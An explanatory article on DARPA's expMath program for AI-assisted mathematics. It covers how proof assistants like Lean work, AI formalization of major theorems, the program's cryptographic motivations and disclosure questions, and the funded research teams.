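# DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics program (expMath): AI co-authors for mathematical research

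## Proofs, lemmas and proof assistants

Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, is a three-year research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military. DARPA announced the program in 2025, and Patrick Shafto manages it. Its founding document, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), gives the aim as an AI collaborator that speeds up progress in mathematics "by orders of magnitude". Teams in the program are to automate breaking a mathematical problem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and translating between ordinary mathematical prose and a computer language in which software can check a proof.

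DARPA does its research through outside teams. A program manager runs each program for a fixed term, and universities and companies respond to a solicitation, or public call for proposals. The solicitation for expMath came out on 3 March 2025, with full proposals due in mid-July. DARPA planned several awards and a single 36-month term, with an evaluation every six months. It told bidders to budget for a start on 1 January 2026. Between evaluations, government staff visit the teams and hold monthly calls with them. The work is unclassified, and the agency did not expect to restrict the publication of fundamental research.

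### Theorems, proofs and lemmas

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. One example is that the sum of two even numbers is always even. Cases such as 4 + 10 and 6 + 28 make this plausible, but there are infinitely many pairs of even numbers, so nobody can check them all. A proof covers every pair at once. An even number is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2k and 2m. Their sum is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is also twice a whole number. Each step follows from a definition or a rule of arithmetic and holds for any even numbers.

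The argument doesn't depend on the number 2 either. The same steps show that if a whole number d divides both a and b, then d divides a + b. A mathematician might well prove this general statement first, then set d to 2 to get the fact about even numbers. A statement proved on the way to another is called a lemma. This one also works for multiples of 7 or 100, and mathematicians value lemmas they can reuse in this way. DARPA uses the word more broadly, to include other intermediate structure such as propositions and definitions.

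Research proofs run to tens or hundreds of pages, even though authors skip steps that specialists can fill in and cite earlier papers instead of repeating them. A version with every logical step would be too long to read, but a skipped step may be false.

Fermat's last theorem has supplied examples of this for almost two centuries. It states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. (For n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3, 4 and 5.) Pierre de Fermat claimed a proof in 1637 but left none behind. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* (2015) recounts that in 1847 Augustin Louis Cauchy and Gabriel Lamé each believed he had found one. Both worked in an enlarged number system and relied on a lemma they had neither stated nor proved, that numbers there split into primes in only one way, as 6 splits into 2 × 3 among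 the ordinary whole numbers. Ernst Kummer showed that this can fail. If one admits a number √−5, whose square is −5, then 6 also equals (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5).

### The gap in Wiles's proof

Andrew Wiles, a mathematician at Princeton, stated the step that failed in his proof of Fermat's last theorem. In 1986 Ken Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow if a large class of elliptic curves (curves with a certain kind of cubic equation) had a property called modularity. Wiles spent seven years trying to prove that they did. He reduced the problem to finding an upper bound on the size of an algebraic object called the Selmer group, which he obtained by extending a method developed by another mathematician, Flach. He presented the proof in three lectures in Cambridge, England, on 21–23 June 1993.

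He then submitted a 200-page manuscript to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided it among six reviewers. One of them, Nick Katz, went through his share line by line with a French colleague, Luc Illusie, and emailed Wiles whenever they could not follow a step. For two months Wiles answered each question, but in late August, Nautilus reports, he sent an answer that did not satisfy them. Wiles (1995) writes in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* that by the autumn he could see that the construction behind the bound was incomplete and possibly flawed.

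Richard Taylor, a former student, joined Wiles in January 1994. They tried to patch the construction, then in the spring began a different argument, which reached a dead end in late August. In September Wiles took a last look at the failed step, partly to work out exactly why it failed. On the 19th he saw that an approach he had abandoned in 1991 would work. The proof appeared in two papers in May 1995.

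DARPA cites this episode in its solicitation as evidence that proving lemmas is slow. The repair came almost thirteen months after the reviewers' objection, and two leading specialists worked on it for most of that time. Yet most of the proof survived, including Ribet's link between modularity and Fermat and much of Wiles's work leading up to the bound. Wiles and Taylor had to replace one part of the proof.

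Other proofs have waited longer for acceptance. In 1998 Thomas Hales claimed to have proved that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the densest way to pack spheres, and his colleagues took more than a decade to be convinced. In an article in the Indian newspaper Mint, Shafto calls trust the "core bottleneck in mathematics".

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant hands the checking to software. The user writes a statement as code and supplies a proof, also as code, and the software accepts the proof or rejects it. Such programs have existed for decades; one of them, Isabelle, dates from 1986. Most AI-assisted mathematics now uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013 and which a nonprofit organization now develops. Here is the fact about even numbers in Lean:

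```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : 2 ∣ a) (hb : 2 ∣ b) : 2 ∣ a + b :=
  Nat.dvd_add ha hb
```

`Nat` stands for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the upright bar means "divides". In English, the statement is "Let a and b be natural numbers. Suppose that 2 divides a (call this assumption ha) and that 2 divides b (call this assumption hb). Then 2 divides a + b." The sign `:=` ends the statement and begins the proof, which applies the lemma `Nat.dvd_add` to ha and hb. That lemma is the general one about d from above, which is already proved in the library that comes with Lean.

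Lean checks such a proof much as other programming languages check for type errors, such as passing a word to a function that needs a number. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The lemma `Nat.dvd_add` behaves like a function that takes a proof that d divides one number and a proof that d divides another, and returns a proof that d divides their sum. Given ha and hb, it returns a proof that 2 divides a + b. A small part of Lean called the kernel works out this result and compares it with the statement. They match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the user had claimed that 2 divides a + b + 1, the kernel would have rejected the same proof.

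Most of Lean lies outside the kernel. Users rarely write long proofs in full. Instead, they use tactics, small programs that search for steps or carry out routine algebra. A faulty tactic does little harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. Trusting a Lean proof therefore mainly means trusting the kernel and a few axioms, the assumptions from which everything else follows.

Lean is software, and it has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since patched, that let Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that this helps because a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. No kernel can check whether the Lean statement means what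 the mathematician intended.

### Mathlib and the blueprint

The proof above fits on one line because someone had already proved the lemma. For more advanced material, Lean's users rely on Mathlib, a shared library they began in 2017. By May 2025 it held more than 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions. If Mathlib has nothing on a subject, users must build the definitions and basic results themselves before proving the theorem they care about.

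Mathematicians call this translation into a proof assistant's language formalization, and doing it by hand is laborious. In a comment on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a researcher who had formalized a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, recalls that the advice from the project was to avoid attempting such a thing because it was too painful.

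Large formalizations need many contributors, who usually organize their work with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that splits a proof into linked lemmas. Software displays the blueprint as a graph, like the one on the blog kirancodes.me, where each node is a definition, lemma or theorem and its colour shows how far its formalization has progressed.

The graph on that blog comes from the formalization of Marton's conjecture, which concerns strings of zeros and ones of a fixed length. Two strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, so 101 + 011 = 110. A collection of strings is called a subspace if it is closed, meaning that the sum of any two members is also a member. Katalin Marton conjectured that a collection A must lie close to a subspace if it is nearly closed, meaning that the set of all sums of two members is at most K times as large as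 A. The project's code repository, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, gives the precise version, in which A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A.

Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved this in *On a conjecture of Marton* (2023). The paper appeared in November 2023, and on the 13th of that month Tao set up a public channel for the formalization on Lean Zulip (2023), the chat server for Lean users. He based the blueprint largely on the paper and divided it into pieces small enough for one person to formalize. Volunteers could then prove a single lemma in Lean without following the whole argument, while mathematicians who understood the argument could improve the blueprint without knowing Lean. Contributors could work in parallel because Lean lets a user assume a lemma provisionally and prove what depends on it first.

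The proof uses Shannon entropy, a measure of the information in a random quantity, so the volunteers also had to develop the inequalities that entropy obeys. By late November, participants expected to finish within a week or two. Tao (2023) wrote on November 27 that maintaining the blueprint was as important as writing the Lean code and required somewhat different skills. He could write most of the blueprint in advance only because the proof was fairly short and elementary.

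*Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in 𝔽₂ⁿ* (Liao, 2024) later lowered the exponent from 12 to 9. *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, a page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, records that the volunteers then formalized an earlier improvement of Liao's, took up his further refinement and began moving their general results into Mathlib. In 2014 Tao had told a panel of prize-winning mathematicians that hundreds of people might one day work on a single project and have a computer check the result. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), this idea met with more disbelief than anything else in the discussion.

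People did the work on Marton's conjecture, but by September 2026 AI systems were filling in structures of the same kind. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes a platform called Prove2Me that keeps mathematical statements in a single tree, linked by Lean proofs, so that people and AI agents can work on different branches in parallel. The AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude, working largely autonomously on this platform, formalized Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. The formalization has 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community effort to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled the code himself. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on Buzzard's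 blog, identifies the argument as a 1995 exposition of the proof by Wiles and Taylor, so the achievement was translating existing mathematics into Lean.

### Why pair a language model with a checker

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It can write prose, computer code and mathematical arguments, but what it writes can be plausible and still wrong. Tao, in Mint, likens how such models work through a problem to a "stream of consciousness", whereas a human mathematician would usually sketch a plan first. In March 2026, according to the same article, Donald Knuth of Stanford and his colleague Filip Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem about routes. The model solved the odd-numbered cases. When they pressed it on the even-numbered ones, its work deteriorated until it could no longer write and run its own exploratory programs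 correctly. A few weeks later another researcher settled those cases with a different model.

A proof assistant makes this unreliability much less of a problem, since the kernel applies the same test to every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. A model can fail a thousand times at a lemma, and the user only has to read the attempt that passes. Failed attempts are useful too, because Lean reports where a proof fails and the model can revise that part. For example, Aristotle, a system from the American startup Harmonic, translates a user's proof into Lean, tries to fix small errors and fills in the steps that the author skipped.

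A proof that passes a proof assistant's check may still be very hard to read. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, concedes that understanding Aristotle's output takes some work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to digest. DARPA holds that mathematics advances through better understanding, not technical correctness alone, so it asks its teams to translate both from prose into Lean and from Lean into prose.

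## Why a defense agency wants faster pure mathematics

DARPA argues in its solicitation that mathematics is the source of the most transformative technological advances, but that it progresses slowly. This is partly because mathematicians must search by hand for lemmas that would break a problem into manageable parts, and then prove those lemmas, and both tasks are laborious. DARPA groups the two tasks into one problem, which it calls abstraction, and hypothesizes that automating it will speed up mathematics by orders of magnitude. The agency adds that the United States "may not have decades" to deal with practical problems that have hard mathematics at their core.

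### From theorems to technology

In a footnote supporting the opening claim, DARPA writes that mathematics "arguably won World War II" through the atomic bomb, jet propulsion and the breaking of the Enigma cipher, and later made the US a superpower through the computer and simulation. Enigma is the best of these examples. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski used the theory of permutations, a branch of pure algebra, to work out the wiring of the German cipher machine. The bomb and the jet engine required a great deal of calculation, but physicists and engineers did much of the work, and most of the mathematics was applied.

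The program pays for pure mathematics only. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) answers questions that prospective bidders asked that spring. When one asked whether DARPA was interested in effects on science, engineering, business or software, the agency replied that the program focuses on pure math. It also said that applications such as software verification would not count in the evaluation of proposals or results. Asked whether "professional-level math" included applied mathematics, statistics or mathematical physics, DARPA wrote "Pure math (proof-based)."

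Someone else therefore has to turn the program's theorems into technology, and that can take a long time. RSA, a widely used method of encryption that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, relies on a theorem about remainders that Leonhard Euler proved in the 1760s. For most of the two centuries in between, faster mathematics would not have brought RSA any closer, because nobody had the computers to run it or the networks that made it useful. Still, nobody in 1800 could have predicted that banks would depend on Euler's theorem. That is a good reason to fund pure mathematics broadly, but doubling the supply of theorems wouldn't necessarily double the pace of invention, because a technology may be held up by something other than missing mathematics.

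### Is mathematics slow?

DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025), which publicized the solicitation, notes that mathematical breakthroughs have sometimes taken decades or even centuries. It attributes this partly to how mathematicians work, developing proofs on chalkboards, alone or in small groups, and publishing in journals. Fermat's last theorem, for example, took more than 350 years to prove. But old problems are famous partly because earlier attempts to solve them failed, so their ages are a poor guide to the usual pace of mathematics.

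*Developing a 21st Century Global Library for Mathematics Research* (2014) gives yearly counts of mathematics papers from three collections: MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of journal articles; Web of Science, a commercial index; and arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) estimates growth in other fields since 1945.

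| Publications | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MathSciNet | 2006–2012 | 3.2% |
| Mathematics, Web of Science | 2008–2012 | 3.2% |
| Mathematics, arXiv | 2008–2012 | 13.9% |
| Physical and technical sciences | after 1945 | 5.5% |
| Life sciences | after 1945 | 4.8% |

The growth rates for mathematics are calculated from the first and last totals in each series. At 3.2 percent a year, the number of mathematics papers doubles in about 22 years, compared with 13 years in the physical and technical sciences and 15 in the life sciences. Mathematics looks slower on this measure, though the periods and databases differ. The arXiv figure probably overstates growth because more mathematicians were starting to post papers there. The field was still producing many papers, with more than 92,000 articles listed in MathSciNet for 2012 alone.

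Paper counts are a weak test of DARPA's claim, because the claim is about progress. Wiles's years of work on Fermat's last theorem added two papers to the 1995 total, the same as two minor notes would have. AI could make such counts even less informative, as evidence from software security suggests. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares reports of software vulnerabilities in 2025 and 2026. The number of reports rose dramatically, but databases of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited grew much more slowly, and the more severe categories generally accelerated less than the rest. If AI has a similar effect on mathematics, the number of published theorems could grow much faster than mathematicians' understanding.

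### Would automating two tasks be enough?

DARPA's account of the two tasks, finding lemmas and proving them, is more useful than its general complaint about slowness because it gives engineers something to build. Mathematicians find lemmas by using their knowledge and experience to try out candidates until they have a set that would together prove the theorem. Ideally, the lemmas also apply to other problems. Proving them is slow and iterative, as Wiles found. Formalization could help, but in its solicitation DARPA called translation between prose and a proof assistant's language "exceedingly difficult." It also complained that AI researchers were aiming at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and had neglected abstraction in favor of purely statistical methods.

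The hoped-for gain seems less far-fetched because lemmas could be reused. A system that kept producing general lemmas would shorten the work on later problems as well as the current one, and the time saved would add up.

Some arithmetic points the other way. Suppose that finding and proving lemmas makes up a share f of the work on a problem, and that a machine does this share 100 times faster, which is the speed-up DARPA sets as a goal. Then the whole job goes faster by a factor of

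1 / ((1 − f) + f/100).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If f is one half, the whole job goes about twice as fast. If f is 90 percent, it goes about nine times as fast, and at 99 percent, still only about 50 times. Mathematicians would work 100 times faster overall only if they spent no time on anything else, but they also choose problems, read one another's papers, and explain and referee results. DARPA gives no estimate of f. Proof assistants might reduce the time spent on refereeing, which was considerable for Hales's sphere-packing proof, but they don't help mathematicians decide which theorems are worth proving.

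Amdahl's law assumes that people go on doing the same job. If proving a lemma took minutes instead of weeks, a mathematician could try a hundred ways of breaking up a problem and keep the best one, or take on problems that nobody now has time for. The hypothesis is plausible if proving lemmas faster changes what mathematicians attempt, but much less plausible if it only saves time on existing projects. The AI-assisted proofs of 2026 are a first test.

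### The hard problems on DARPA's list

DARPA names six practical problems that it expects better mathematics to help with:

- quicker ways to factor semiprimes, which are products of two primes
- climate models that give sharper results and take less computing power
- AI algorithms that run faster, work better and are safer
- quantum computers that work well enough to be useful
- an understanding of how ecological systems and food supplies fail
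- theories of cybersecurity that still apply to very large systems

Factoring fits the program best. Anyone who knows what a prime is can understand the problem, and a solution would consist of an algorithm and a proof that it runs quickly. Cybersecurity theory fits well too. Cryptographers often prove that anyone who could break a certain scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard, and these proofs can be split into lemmas like any others.

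Faster proofs would help mathematicians design algorithms for quantum computers and codes to correct their errors, but building a machine whose components stay undisturbed for long enough is a problem for physicists and engineers. Faster proofs would also help only partly with AI algorithms. A theorem can guarantee that a training method settles on a good answer, but usually under simplifying assumptions that large AI systems don't meet.

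The connection to climate models is looser. These models divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and approximate how air and water move between cells. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians have long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a point where the equations break down. Climate scientists don't need the answer to run their models. Much of their difficulty comes from clouds and other processes smaller than a grid cell, limited computing power, and gaps in observations. A theorem about the errors of a particular numerical method would help them more, but many mathematicians would call that applied work.

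Ecology and food security are even less directly connected to pure mathematics. Mathematicians can prove that a model ecosystem collapses when some quantity passes a threshold, but someone still has to measure whether a real ecosystem behaves like the model.

DARPA asked bidders for the evaluation work to concentrate on partial differential equations, number theory and computational complexity (the study of how many steps a problem requires). Modern encryption relies on the last two, so the security case for the program is strongest in cryptography, where a theorem can have practical consequences almost at once.

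### Why fast factoring would break RSA

RSA lets people send someone a secret message without first agreeing on a key. The recipient chooses two primes, say 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, together with an exponent, here 3. To send the number 7, anyone can calculate 7³ = 343, divide by 55 and send the remainder, which is 13. The recipient raises 13 to a secret exponent, 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7, the original message.

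To find the secret exponent, the recipient subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results, getting 4 × 10 = 40. The recipient then chooses 27 because 3 × 27 = 81 is one more than a multiple of 40. By Euler's theorem, 7 raised to the 81st power leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55. An eavesdropper knows 55, 3 and 13 but needs 27 to read the message. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 × 11 can calculate 40, then 27, and can read everything sent to this recipient.

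Factoring 55 is easy, but the numbers in real RSA keys are commonly 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root of such a number would take more than 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Mathematicians have much better methods, but no published method can factor a number this large on ordinary computers in a practical amount of time. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but people trust RSA because decades of attempts to find one have failed.

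Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, or P, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. If the steps needed for factoring equaled the cube of the number of digits, a 617-digit number would take about 235 million steps, which a laptop could manage in seconds. If they equaled the tenth power, it would take about 8 × 10²⁷ steps, or some 250 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. So a proof that factoring is in P would alarm cryptographers, but it might not break any keys.

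A practical method for fast factoring would let attackers read RSA-encrypted messages, including ones they recorded earlier. They could also forge digital signatures, which show who issued a message or software update and that nobody has altered it. RSA is the most widely used encryption standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Many other systems use elliptic curves, which rely on a different mathematical problem, so fast factoring alone would not break them.

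A defense agency might both want and fear a fast factoring method. DARPA chooses proposals partly by whether they serve its mission to "create or prevent technological surprise". If US researchers found the method first, the government could replace RSA in its own systems before a rival broke them, and could read the messages of rivals who were slower to switch.

Governments already had a reason to replace RSA, because in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time. Nobody has built such a machine, but in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand one. Much of this cryptography uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

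### Open research and weaknesses in encryption

DARPA wants the program's work to be shared. The work is unclassified, and the agency expects no limits on publishing fundamental research. It encourages open-source licenses and code repositories that outside researchers can inspect. When choosing proposals, it considers whether the intellectual property terms would let mathematicians and AI researchers build on the results. Foreign organizations may take part if they comply with export controls and security rules.

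In the University of Maryland's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*, the researcher Hajiaghayi describes the project's aim as a foundation for people and AI to work together on hard problems in science and engineering. His enthusiasm is unsurprising, since DARPA funds his team.

In DARPA's announcement, Shafto presented the program as necessary for continued US technological leadership, but he also hoped it would put powerful mathematical tools "at everyone's fingertips". These aims are hard to reconcile, because "everyone" would include foreign codebreakers. If the tools are open, the US can gain an advantage only by having them slightly earlier or by using them better.

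The solicitation contains no procedure for handling a result that weakens encryption now in use. DARPA can ask a team to accept restrictions if its work goes beyond fundamental research. But a new factoring algorithm would be fundamental research by any ordinary definition.

AI companies had to make decisions of this kind in 2026. In July Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, had developed an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. HAWK's designers had relied on the difficulty of matching one lattice with another. The attack halved the scheme's effective key size, which reduces the number of steps needed to break it to the square root of the original number, for example from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴.

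Anthropic published the full technical details and code demonstrating the attack. This put no one's messages at risk, because HAWK was still a candidate in a NIST competition and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that nobody had deployed it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29. One of them, Leo Ducas, told Leiden University (2026) that the scheme had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously. NIST holds open competitions so that researchers will find such flaws before anyone depends on a scheme.

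On November 30 Anthropic released four more papers about standards that NIST had already adopted, with results from an internal research version of Claude. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM, which sets up shared encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption.

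A panel of 21 independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined the attack. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the panel found that it could beat earlier methods on lattice problems much larger than those the standards use. At the sizes in the standards, it would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. Theoretical improvements often help only on large problems. For example, a method that takes 1,000 × n² steps is faster than one that takes n³ steps only when n is greater than 1,000.

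The papers appeared after two weeks of rumors that an AI company had broken RSA. Tom's Hardware traces some of these to a November 24 blog comment by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing specialist at the University of Texas. He wrote that he had heard many rumors of one or both leading labs "sitting on Factoring in P", but didn't know how much to believe them. He later struck the comment through. Nobody has publicly confirmed the rumor. Anthropic's papers were unrelated to RSA, which outside experts could establish quickly because Anthropic had published them in full.

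On December 2 the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately (NSA, 2026). AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". A US official declined to name the companies but said the discoveries were different from the results in Anthropic's papers, according to a Wall Street Journal article that appears in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The public reports don't identify the weakness or the systems it affects, and they give no evidence that it involves factoring.

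The government also tried to prevent alarm. The NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But the NSA also wrote that AI models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems has "real implications" for cryptography, as quoted in PJ Media's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026), an article on a partisan news site. This supports DARPA's view that pure mathematics matters to national security, at least in cryptography.

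The case for immediate publication is much weaker when people already depend on a system. A practical factoring method in an open repository would give attackers a long head start, because they could read it the day it came out, while replacing encryption takes years. MeriTalk reports that federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to post-quantum methods for establishing keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures, and until 2035 for the remaining systems. Some devices have signature checks built into their hardware, which the NSA warns may be impossible to update.

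Secrecy also has drawbacks. Organizations that don't know which systems are weak can't tell which to replace first, and independent cryptographers can't check whether the danger is real. A former official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the AI labs' silence during the November rumors "a clown show". Withholding a method also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. CBS News explains that intelligence agencies in the US and elsewhere store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. A second team with similar tools may also find the same method.

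Researchers can reveal part of a result. For example, someone with a fast factoring method could prove they had one by publishing the factors of a large number that nobody else had managed to factor. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, and the method would stay secret while organizations replaced their keys.

Open-source software makes this harder for the program than for a company. Anthropic can hold back both a result and the model that found it, but a university team that has released its code can hold back only the result. Others could then run the same software on the same problem. The danger is probably small for now, since the 2026 findings came from companies with far more computing power than most university groups have. DARPA's teams could still agree in advance to show NIST and the NSA any attack on currently used encryption before posting it. Nothing in the solicitation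 prevents such an agreement, and AI companies made similar private disclosures to the government in 2026.

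## From the solicitation to thirteen research teams

DARPA issued its first notice of expMath on February 7, 2025, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces expMath program*, and awarded the first contracts a little over a year later. In the notice, the agency wrote that systems for automatic formalization performed poorly and could not yet handle even problems from graduate textbooks. Proposals were due by mid-July.

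| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 7, 2025 | DARPA gives first notice of the program |
| April 23, 2025 | Proposers Day, an information meeting for bidders |
| April 30, 2025 | DARPA posts the solicitation |
| May 15, 2025 | Deadline for optional abstracts |
| July 15, 2025 | Deadline for full proposals, extended from July 8 |
| March 18, 2026 | UCLA's contract begins |
| March 21, 2026 | DARPA selects 13 teams, according to UCLA |
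| March 2026 | Kickoff meeting in Arlington, Virginia |
| March 18, 2029 | UCLA's contract ends |

Two of these dates differ from the ones in DARPA's own documents. The second amendment to the solicitation misprints the posting date as March 3, 2025. The original document is dated April 30, and a log of DARPA's postings shows that the first version went up that afternoon. DARPA's *expMath Proposers Day* (2025), the page for the April 23 meeting, still called the solicitation "anticipated".

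The other error is in *expMath*, DARPA's web page for the program, which puts the kickoff in March 2025. The year is almost certainly a misprint for 2026, and DARPA doesn't give the day. Nobody could have submitted a proposal by March 2025. DARPA had planned for the first meeting of the teams' lead researchers to serve as the kickoff, and it had no teams until 2026. The page also describes several talks at the event as relevant to expMath "performers", DARPA's word for the researchers it funds.

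The selection date is uncertain too. UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026) reports that DARPA selected 13 university-based teams on March 21. But HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026), an entry in a database of government contracts, lists March 18 as the start of UCLA's contract, so DARPA must have chosen at least that team by then. The entry also lists 43 bids. If that figure covers the whole solicitation, DARPA funded about three bids in ten.

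Patrick Shafto presented the program at Proposers Day and, according to DARPA's page, was still its manager at the kickoff, where he gave the opening overview. DARPA's managers serve fixed terms, so someone else may be in charge by the time UCLA's contract ends in 2029.

### Builders and evaluators

DARPA divides the work into two technical areas (TAs). TA1 teams build the AI systems and TA2 teams test them. An organization could bid for both areas, but DARPA would let it work in only one, even as a subcontractor. About a month before each six-monthly evaluation, the TA1 teams hand over complete, working software. The TA2 teams then test whether, and how quickly, it can find and prove lemmas that they have removed from papers and textbooks.

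This separation makes the results more believable. Researchers who test their own system can leave out awkward problems or keep adjusting the system until its score improves. Under DARPA's rules, the TA1 teams must find their own training data, and the evaluators use different data for the tests.

DARPA also expects the teams to collaborate within and across the two areas. Every award includes an information-sharing agreement, and the lead researchers meet about every six months to present their findings and review the evaluations. The evaluators will therefore be in regular contact with the people whose systems they test, and will have to avoid revealing the test problems.

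The tests cover only part of what DARPA wants. DARPA describes the goal as an AI co-author, but when a bidder asked whether tools should work with a person or alone, it replied that the evaluations would focus on fully automated systems. It told another bidder that it was not studying how mathematicians and AI systems collaborate. A system that needs a mathematician's guidance could therefore do badly in the tests even if mathematicians found it very useful. Another system could prove most of the missing lemmas by itself and still be a poor partner, for example because nobody could follow its proofs.

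DARPA did not plan to eliminate any teams during the program, although in some of its other programs teams compete in phases and only the strongest continue. This plan lets a team try a risky method without having to produce quick results, but a weak team may stay in the program for three years.

DARPA keeps some control over the money. UCLA's contract is worth up to $5,046,736, but the agency had committed only about $443,000 when the contract began. DARPA scheduled the first evaluation for six months after the contracts started, in about September 2026.

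### Four known teams

DARPA's web page for the program doesn't name the 13 teams, but four are known from award announcements. Three are building AI systems, which puts them in TA1. According to FirstIgnite, Jesse Wolfson of the University of California, Irvine, leads the fourth, a $2.6 million project with the University of Southern California to study whether AI helps mathematicians with their current research.

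UCLA has the largest of the known awards. The computer scientist Wei Wang leads its project, ALPHA, which stands for Accelerated Formal Proof Synthesis with Neuro-Symbolic Automation. The other members are the mathematicians Terence Tao and Andrea Bertozzi and the computer scientists Kai-Wei Chang, Nanyun Peng and Amit Sahai. A neuro-symbolic system combines a neural network, such as a language model, with software that follows explicit rules. ALPHA's rules come from the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle.

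The UCLA team plans to automate splitting theorems into lemmas, suggesting new proof strategies, and translating prose proofs into formal ones and back. It will focus on partial differential equations, number theory and complexity theory, the three subjects DARPA asked the evaluators to cover.

In UCLA Mathematics' *UCLA Research Team Signs $5M Contract with DARPA for AI Research*, Tao describes the challenge as "automatically decomposing and then formalizing mathematical proofs at scale". The team will use knowledge graphs, networks that record how pieces of information are related. Tao hopes the work will lead to new ways of using the mathematical literature. In 2023 he wrote most of the blueprint for formalizing Marton's conjecture himself. ALPHA would produce such structures automatically and for many more papers.

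Published proofs are a sensible place to start because there are many of them, and their authors have usually divided them into lemmas already. But a system that can divide up a finished proof may not be able to find lemmas for a theorem that nobody has proved, because it has to guess which intermediate statements are both true and useful without an existing argument to work from.

The New York University project, "A Human-Centered Framework for AI-Mathematician Collaboration in Research-Level Mathematics", gives more attention to the mathematician. The team, led by Claudio Silva and Chinmay Hegde, wants to translate automatically between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use to write papers. It also wants its AI assistants to learn how individual mathematicians write and reason about proofs.

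NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* reports that an expert may need from a day to several weeks to formalize one page by hand. A 200-page manuscript like the one Wiles submitted would take 200 working days at a day a page, or more than 11 years at three weeks a page.

By September 2026 Claude had formalized Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, so the NYU team has to improve on other AI systems as well as hand translation. The team's focus on individual mathematicians may help, because 13 million lines of Lean are of little use to someone who wants to check one doubtful step or try a different lemma.

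The third TA1 project is GENIUS (Generative Exploration for Novel Inference in Unsolved Mathematics), a $2.6 million collaboration between the University of Maryland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mohammad Hajiaghayi of Maryland leads it with his colleague Reza Ghanadan and with Erik Demaine and Ankur Moitra of MIT. Eight to 10 graduate students will work on it.

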